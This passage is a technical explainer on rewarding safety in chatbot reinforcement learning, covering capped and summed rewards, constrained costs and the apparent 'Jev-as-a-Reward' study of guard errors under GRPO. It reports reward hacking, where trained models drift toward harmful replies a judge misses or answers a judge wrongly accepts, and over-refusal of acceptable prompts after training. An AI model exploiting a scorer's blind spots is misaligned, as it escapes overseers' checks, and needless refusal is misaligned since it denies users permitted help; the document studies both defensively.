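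A developer could also set a separate cap for controversial replies. With a cap of 0, the advantages in the example are +1.13 for the safe answer, +0.70 for the harm-reduction advice, −0.38 for the refusal and −1.45 for the unsafe reply. Choosing this cap involves the same judgement as choosing λ.

Qwen's experiment can't show which treatment of controversial replies works best. The hybrid reward differs from the guard-only reward in its helpfulness score, its penalty for refusals, its scale and perhaps how it treats controversial replies. Any of these could have contributed to the change in safety or refusals. To isolate the effect of how controversial replies are treated, the team would have to compare two hybrid runs that differ only in whether the −10 cap covers those replies.

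### When a cap relies on a wrong label

A cap works only when the guard assigns the right label. If the guard had called the directions to a dealer Safe, that reply would have received its full helpfulness score of 3 instead of −10. It would then have beaten the safe answer. The helpfulness term thus gives the chatbot a reason to produce harmful replies that the guard misses, whereas the guard-only reward would at least value them no more than harmless ones. (*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares forms of reward by whether harm escapes the judge and helpfulness survives.)

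Errors in the refusal flag can also distort the reward. On WildGuardTest, the guard that supplied Qwen's rewards detected 98.4% of refusals, but only 83.3% of the replies it flagged were refusals. If the same happened during training, some safe and useful answers would have received −5. Answers that decline one part of a request and help with the rest seem especially likely to be wrongly flagged, since they contain the wording of a refusal. The share of wrong flags would differ on the training prompts because it depends on how common refusals are there.

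### Adding points for safety and compliance

Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL), the method in the 2026 paper that tested WildJailbreak's benign prompts, trains a chatbot to look up written safety rules when it thinks they might apply. Its reward adds the points from Qwen3Guard described earlier, which depend on the type of prompt. On a harmful prompt, a safe refusal earns full points. The researchers call prompts sensitive if they sound risky but deserve an answer, such as "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" On these, the chatbot earns points for both safety and compliance:

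| Reply to a sensitive prompt | Safety | Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt receives twice the reward of a safe refusal. In a group with one safe answer, one unsafe answer and two safe refusals, standard GRPO would give the unsafe answer an advantage of +0.30 and each refusal −0.90, so training would encourage the unsafe answer.

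Scoring an unsafe answer above a safe refusal is partly defensible here, because the sensitive prompts are supposed to be harmless and an Unsafe label on an answer to one of them may well be the guard's mistake. But if a harmful prompt ends up in the sensitive set, the reward trains the chatbot to answer it. Any sum of this kind has the same problem when compliance earns more points than safety. Swapping the two values, so that safety earns 1.0 and compliance 0.5, would put the safe refusal above the unsafe answer and leave the safe answer at 1.5.

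The description of the reward doesn't specify how many points a controversial reply gets. The researchers count controversial replies as harmful when they evaluate safety, but they may have treated them differently in training.

A small term in a summed reward can also have a large effect. The ASCL chatbot tended to consult the rules too often, so in one experiment the researchers deducted 0.1 from its reward whenever it did so on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 steps, it had stopped consulting them on those prompts. This is probably because GRPO amplifies small differences in reward, and when every reply in a group is safe and compliant, the deduction is the only difference left.

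ASCL's results are strong on safety and mixed on over-refusal. For Qwen3-4B, average safety over five test sets rose from 65.7% to 98.9%, while average over-refusal stayed at 6.0%. The average hides changes in opposite directions:

| Over-refusal by Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| WildJailbreak (benign) | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| WildGuardTest (benign) | 1.9% | 4.3% |
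| OKTest | 5.3% | 9.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 19.8% | 6.0% |

Over-refusal fell only on OR-Bench-Hard, which comes from the same benchmark as the sensitive training prompts. It rose on all four other sets, from an average of 2.6% to 6.0%. The 8-billion-parameter chatbot shows the same pattern. Qwen3Guard also judged both safety and compliance in these tests, so the chatbot may partly have learned to score well with that guard.

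Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot learned to imitate about 3,400 model-written examples. This stage alone brought safety to 96.0% but over-refusal to 16.3%, so the reward mainly helped by reducing needless refusals. Without either the imitation stage or the rule lookups, reinforcement learning fell more than 10 points short on safety at all three model sizes.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

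In Rule Based Rewards, OpenAI's 2024 method, a fitting procedure chooses the points. Mu and colleagues divided a written policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$R = h + \sum_i w_i \phi_i,$$

where $h$ is again a helpfulness score. For each prompt, the policy specifies whether the chatbot should refuse briefly, refuse with sympathy or comply, and this determines how replies should rank. The weights $w_i$ minimise the average of

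$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\bigr)$$

over pairs of replies. The loss for a pair is zero only when the better reply leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose a bomb recipe has a helpfulness score of 4 and a polite refusal has a score of 1. The rules must then score the refusal at least 4 points higher than the recipe, to close the gap of 3 and give the refusal the required lead of 1. The weights therefore suit one helpfulness model, and a developer who changes that model should fit them again. This takes only a couple of minutes on a laptop because each type of response has about 20 features.

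Fitting the weights makes it less likely that a high helpfulness score will outweigh a low safety score, but doesn't prevent it. The fitted weights may rank even some of the examples used for fitting in the wrong order. During training, the chatbot could also find harmful replies with higher helpfulness scores than any of those examples. A cap would still limit the reward for such replies, provided the guard recognised the harm.

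Human evaluators compared three chatbots on 283 prompts that should be answered and 70 that should be refused. The table gives the share of replies without forbidden content and the share of acceptable prompts that the chatbot didn't refuse.

| Training | No forbidden content | No over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

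The fitted rules resulted in slightly lower safety than human ratings but avoided most of the needless refusals. The safety gap was wider in a larger automated evaluation, at 94.0% for the fitted rules and 99.0% for human ratings.

Mu and colleagues also found that a higher proportion of prompts calling for refusal made the chatbot safer but increased over-refusal. Qwen used only harmful prompts, while ASCL's reinforcement learning used 923 harmful and 2,500 sensitive ones, so some of the difference in their results may come from the prompts rather than the rewards.

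### Limiting the average cost

A trainer can also set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with the harm score called the cost. A reply is harmful if its cost is above zero and safe if it is below. Annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and they agreed with one another more often on these questions (69.0% and 66.5%) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

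Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most zero. That is difficult to guarantee for every possible reply, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. During training, the chatbot receives

$$r = h - w c,$$

where $c$ is the cost and $w$ is a weight that changes over time. If the average cost is above the limit, $w$ rises; if it is below, $w$ falls. (The literature usually calls this weight λ, but it has nothing to do with the middle value.)

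Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful replies by the chatbot Alpaca-7B from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to human annotators. Its helpfulness also improved. Dai and colleagues then compared the changing weight with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 rather than people as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the changing weight. The seven weights were far apart, so a fixed weight between them might have come closer to the changing weight's results.

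There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit without retraining the chatbot. It shows that, under standard conditions, the best solution maximises $h - wc$ minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, with one fixed weight $w$. Raising $w$ never increases the solution's average cost, so a simple search can find the weight at which the cost just meets the limit. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search gave a weight of 0.6. When the researchers used the weighted score to select the best of several replies, lower weights led to costs above the limit and higher ones sacrificed helpfulness unnecessarily.

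A limit on average cost is therefore a sum whose weight comes from the limit. An unsafe reply still earns more than a safe one when

$$h_{\text{unsafe}} - h_{\text{safe}} > w\,(c_{\text{unsafe}} - c_{\text{safe}}).$$

If the unsafe reply has a cost of 3 and the safe one a cost of −2, then with a weight of 0.6 the unsafe reply must be more than 3 points more helpful to score higher. A weight of 2 raises this to 10 points. A helpful enough reply can therefore score higher despite being unsafe, as long as other replies keep the average cost low. For example, ninety-nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 90 have an average cost of −0.09, which meets a limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, citing their earlier work on rare but severe failures.

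The method also requires scorers that measure different things. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two specialised models. A trainer who used GPT-4o-mini to score helpfulness would count safety twice, and the weight would no longer represent the intended trade-off.

For a three-class guard, an average limit suits controversial replies better than unsafe ones. If each controversial reply counts as 1 and every other reply as 0, a limit of 0.05 on the average means at most 5% of replies may be controversial. Neither λ nor a cap can set this share directly. The homework helper could have a low limit and the charity a high one, with both keeping a cap on replies the guard labels Unsafe.

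## Testing the reward during training

A guard's test-set score measures how well it classifies replies collected before training, but training changes the chatbot's replies. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies to harmful prompts, 100 of which are harmful, and the guard catches 90 of those. Training removes 80 of the 90 because they receive low rewards. The 10 that the guard missed receive high rewards, so their number might grow to 30. The chatbot would then write 40 harmful replies instead of 100, but the guard would catch only 10 of them, so the same guard's recall would fall from 90% to 25%.

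Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing what the trainer intended. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can be misleading, because during training the reward applies only to what the current model writes.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. Two small models trained with GRPO, and a language model that saw each solution but not the correct answer supplied the reward. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 pairings of model and judge improved held-out accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.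 Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so for that model the judge was at fault and not the training recipe. (The smaller model made no clear gain with either reward.)

Better judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. The best judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 88% of the time, yet the share of the smaller model's wrong answers that it accepted rose from 16% to 47% by the end of training.

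Training logs can't show whether some of the replies the scorer accepts are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a scorer that gives 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct reply. The scorer gives the same rewards whether all the accepted replies are correct or some are wrong. The gradients and the resulting model are therefore the same too, and no analysis of the rewards, gradients or model can tell the two cases apart. The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't help, since it contains no information about correctness. That information has to come from outside the training loop, for instance from people who check a sample of accepted replies.

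### The Jev experiment

*Jev-as-a-Reward* is the most detailed test so far of what happens to a safety judge's errors under GRPO. Jev is a commercial judge that outputs only a probability in answer to a fixed yes-or-no question about a reply. The researchers counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. They chose 93% because it was the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts were right on a set of 100 human-labelled replies.

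Before training, Jev was compared with two open guards on 1,609 other replies from WildGuardTest. Jev was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6% for WildGuard. But it still confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies (11.2%). The two guards confidently passed 10.9% and 12.4% when the same proportion of their verdicts counted as confident.

A well-calibrated guard can still make such misses. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 of the replies and wrong about 30 of them, so it was right about 98% of the time, as its probabilities imply. But all 30 errors were harmful replies that it passed, so a policy model that drifts towards these errors will produce more harmful replies. Adding a second guard would help less than its accuracy suggests, because Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 replies, compared with about three if the two guards'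 errors were independent.

The researchers then trained two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps with eight replies to each prompt. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and six rewards treated the replies to them differently:

| Reward | Score for a reply to a harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm |
| Binary | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 50%, otherwise 0 |
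| Delegation | Jev's probability when it is confident, otherwise a 0 or 1 from gpt-4o-mini |
| LLM verdict | A 0 or 1 from gpt-4o-mini for every reply |
| Probability and helpfulness | Same as Probability, with a helpfulness score on the other prompts |
| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm |

On borderline and ordinary prompts, every reward fell as the probability the judge assigned to a refusal rose. Each reward was tested with two random seeds, and the binary and WildGuard rewards were tested only on Llama.

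Two other models measured harm without affecting the rewards. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored all 76,800 replies in each run, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored all the replies to harmful prompts. The researchers used Qwen3Guard under the loose reading, which limits the measurements to clear harm. However, a chatbot that moved from unsafe replies to controversial ones would appear to become safer.

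### The share and the amount of passed harm

The study tracks two numbers. The share is the proportion of harmful replies that the judge confidently passes. The amount is the number of those passed replies divided by all replies to harmful prompts. (The paper calls them the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate.) They can move in opposite directions, as in this illustrative run:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
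|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful replies | 100 | 30 |
| Harmful replies that the judge confidently passes | 15 | 6 |
| Share | 15% | 20% |
| Amount | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The share of harm that the judge misses rises because training removes the harm that it recognises faster. The researchers call this concentration, and users still receive fewer harmful replies of both kinds. The researchers call it escape when the policy model produces more of the missed harm, so that the amount rises as well as the share.

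The test compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. A statistically significant fall in the amount counted as a pass, a significant rise counted as escape, and any other result needed a human audit. Only the rule for the confidence threshold was fixed in advance. The criteria for passing and escape were derived from the same experiments, so another team would have to test them on new runs.

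### Probability and binary rewards

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, with or without the helpfulness score, and the fall was significant in seven. The share rose in most of them. In one Llama run, harmful replies fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, the share rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, and the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%.

The table gives the amount for the main Llama runs, early and late in training, with one column for each seed and reference.

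| Reward | Qwen3Guard, seed 1 | Qwen3Guard, seed 2 | gpt-oss, seed 1 | gpt-oss, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.70% → 0.44% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.25% → 0.47% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.84% → 0.45% |
| Binary | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.42% → 1.98% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| Delegation | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.65% → 2.27% | 1.03% → 1.11% | 0.92% → 1.19% |
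| LLM verdict | 1.67% → 2.71% | 2.17% → 2.60% | 1.03% → 1.17% | 1.41% → 1.29% |
| WildGuard | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

With the binary reward, the amount rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, according to Qwen3Guard. The judge was the same as in the first row, so the difference came from converting its probability to 0 or 1. With the other two rewards that used 0 or 1 verdicts, the amount also rose on Llama under Qwen3Guard, but not significantly, and it fell on Qwen2.5. Nobody has run the binary reward on Qwen2.5, so the effect may be specific to Llama.

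In a later breakdown of the Llama runs, the rise under the binary reward was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points. This result rests on fewer than 60 such prompts in each early window, and with gpt-oss, the change on these prompts was not significant.

The binary reward also gave the chatbot much less to learn from. On harmful prompts, all eight replies received the same reward in 92% of Llama's groups, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. The researchers add that the remaining binary groups gave an "oversized" signal because their rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.06. This is doubtful because their GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the difference.

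The missing signal could explain the escape. Suppose Jev gives seven refusals a 0.1% probability of harm and gives an eighth reply, which is harmful, a 5% probability. The binary reward is 1 for all eight, so the update doesn't discourage the harmful reply. The probability reward is 0.999 for the refusals and 0.95 for the harmful reply, whose advantage is therefore −2.65. GRPO amplifies small differences, which is a problem when they are noise but useful here, because Jev ranks the replies correctly even though it passes all of them. The study didn't test this explanation, and it fails for any harmful reply to which Jev gives as low a probability of harm as a refusal.

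How much signal a reward gives also depends on the model being trained. On Qwen2.5, only 40% of groups had equal rewards under the probability reward. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward can train a model very slowly if it barely separates the replies the model is likely to write. They also prove that the same reward can separate one model's replies well and another's poorly. A trainer who switches to a different model should therefore measure the proportion of groups with equal rewards again.

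WildGuard's probability gave the least clear result. In one run, the share of harmful replies fell from 8.8% to 0.4% and stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard, but rose from 0.95% to 2.01% according to gpt-oss. Of the 310 late replies that gpt-oss counted as harmful, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 Unsafe. Someone using only Qwen3Guard to check the run would have seen no problem. No human audited these runs, so it is unclear which reference was right.

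### Evidence for binary rewards in other tasks

Coarser rewards worked better in two studies outside safety. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to make fewer factual errors. They compared a binary reward, which was 1 if a check against retrieved documents found no contradiction in the reply and 0 otherwise, with a continuous reward based on how many of the reply's claims the documents supported. For Qwen3-4B, the binary reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 43.0% and the continuous one by 29.1%. The continuous reward also damaged the quality of general replies far more. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains chatbots for empathetic conversation, converting a reward model's scores into discrete values improved results and delayed reward hacking.

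These findings conflict less directly with the Jev experiment than they seem to. The continuous score in the factuality study gives partial credit, so a chatbot can raise it by adding easy true claims while leaving a false one in place. Jev's probability gives credit only for a lower estimated chance of harm, not for length or style as such. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, suggests that a continuous reward is safer the closer its score is to the actual goal. A trainer still has to test both forms of reward with the specific guard and chatbot.

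None of these experiments shows how to reward a controversial label. *Jev-as-a-Reward* compares only the full probability with a cut at 50%, and its limitations section lists graded rewards with three or five levels as untested. Giving the label a middle value could delay training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that outputs with a middling reward can attract probability and delay training for an arbitrarily long time if they start out more likely than the best outputs.

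Suppose a chatbot answers a difficult prompt with 60% controversial, 38% unsafe and 2% safe replies. About 85% of groups of eight contain no safe reply. At λ = 0.5, most updates then favour controversial replies over unsafe ones. Once the unsafe replies are gone, most groups contain only controversial replies and provide no training signal. Setting λ to 0 would avoid this but would also remove the reward for moving from unsafe to controversial replies. The chatbot is less likely to get stuck on controversial replies if it can earn the full reward by refusing, and more likely if the reward also penalises refusals. To test whether it gets stuck, a trainer would need runs that differ only in λ, say at 0, 0.5 and 1, with several seeds each.

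### Harm, refusals and helpfulness after training

The researchers also tested the finished chatbots on standard benchmarks. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that succeed. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard measure the share of acceptable requests that the chatbot refuses, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers its answers to the original chatbot's. Each cell shows the results for the two seeds.

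| | HarmBench | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, original** | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Binary | 16.3%, 16.7% | 4.8%, 2.8% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Delegation | 2.3%, 9.7% | 8.0%, 5.2% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
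| WildGuard | 4.0%, 6.3% | 9.6%, 9.6% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
| **Qwen2.5, original** | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The binary reward nearly halved the success of harmful requests on HarmBench, but the amount of passed harm rose during the same runs. Someone who looked only at HarmBench would have accepted the reward.

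The probability reward alone made both chatbots much less helpful. Adding the helpfulness score recovered most of the lost helpfulness on Qwen2.5 and made Llama more helpful than the original model. Over-refusal remains a serious problem, particularly on Qwen2.5, where refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9% under the probability reward. The reward's existing penalty for refusing borderline prompts was evidently not enough to prevent this.

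With only two seeds, the differences between rewards are hard to separate from chance. Results also varied widely within a single run. One Llama run under the LLM verdict had a HarmBench success rate of 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. The experiment updated only small add-on weights in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models or full training could behave differently.

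### What people made of the flagged replies

The figures above depend on the reference models' labels. To check those labels, two annotators independently judged 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe or Controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 8 of these 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), including 2 of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe (11.1%).

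The automatic reference therefore overstated the level of passed harm by a factor of about seven to nine, though the interval runs from roughly four to twenty.

The human labels are not very reliable. The annotators' kappa was 0.21, and when they disagreed, the final label was that of one designated annotator. The 13.3% would rise to 33.3% if one "harmful" vote were enough and fall to zero if both were required. The form offered "harmful", "harmless" and "cannot judge", with no option for a reply whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, so some of these replies may fit the controversial label.

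This also weakens a result about stronger judges. Across the whole audit, 10 confidently passed replies had a final label of harmful. The model used for delegation flagged none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, flagged one each. The models may miss the same kinds of harm as Jev, but their judgments may also match those of the more lenient annotator.

Even if the automatic estimate overstates the level of harm, it can still show the trend correctly, provided people would confirm the same proportion of flagged replies throughout training. The audit can't establish whether they would, because it covers only the end of training and includes no replies from the binary runs. In the first binary run, the estimate rose from 2.41% to 3.93%. If people would confirm 20% of the early cases and 11% of the late ones, the real rate would have fallen from 0.48% to 0.43%.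 The binary reward's failure is therefore well supported when measured by Qwen3Guard's flags, and gpt-oss's results agree, but it is not yet well supported when measured by what people consider harmful.

With enough human labels, a developer can correct an automatic estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing this with the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (another name for recall) and specificity $q_0$ (the share of harmless replies it passes). If the judge flags a proportion $f$ of all replies, the standard estimate of the true proportion is

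$$\theta = \frac{f - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)}.$$

Suppose a reference flags 4% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected estimate is 0.02/0.78, or 2.6%. With a specificity of 97%, it is 1.3%. When harm is rare, a one-point error in specificity can halve the estimate. The estimate therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the human sample and the test replies.

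Reusing one set of human labels for every model may also be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises developers to justify sharing a set between models, because a judge can be more accurate on one model's output than on another's. Its accuracy can likewise differ between a chatbot's outputs before and after training, so an audit should sample both.

### Checks to run during training

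A trainer who uses a three-class guard as the reward can turn these findings into a routine:

1. **Keep the evaluator separate.** Measure harm with a model that has no part in the reward, as the Qwen team did.
2. **Use two references.** Choose them from different developers and report their results separately. When they disagree about whether harm is rising, as they did for WildGuard, have people check the replies behind the difference.
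3. **Plot all three labels.** At λ = 0.5, a chatbot with 90% safe and 10% unsafe replies has an average reward of 0.90, and so does one with 80% safe and 20% controversial replies. Moving from the first to the second leaves the reward curve flat, while the flagged replies double under the strict reading and vanish under the loose one.
4. **Track passed harm as a share and as an amount.** A rising amount is a reason to stop the run. Decide before training how large a rise would count.
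5. **Track refusals on harmful and acceptable prompts separately.** Include a helpfulness measure, and test several checkpoints instead of only the last.
6. **Log the groups with equal rewards.** If nearly all groups give no signal, a few prompts determine the updates, and changing the prompts or the form of the reward may help.
7. **Audit with people.** Sample early and late replies from each guard label, including Safe, and have people label them under an annotation guide like the one outlined earlier.
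8. **Repeat the checks after every guard update.** Score the old test replies with the new version, look for changes in the direction of its errors, and do a new training run with it.

The offline part of the last step is cheap. When Jev's developer released a new version during the study, rescoring 4,324 replies cost $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of the verdicts in each dataset, and the new one missed 29 harmful replies with high confidence, compared with 30 for the old one. Reselecting the confidence threshold would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two replies, so the researchers kept 0.93, which still met their accuracy rule.
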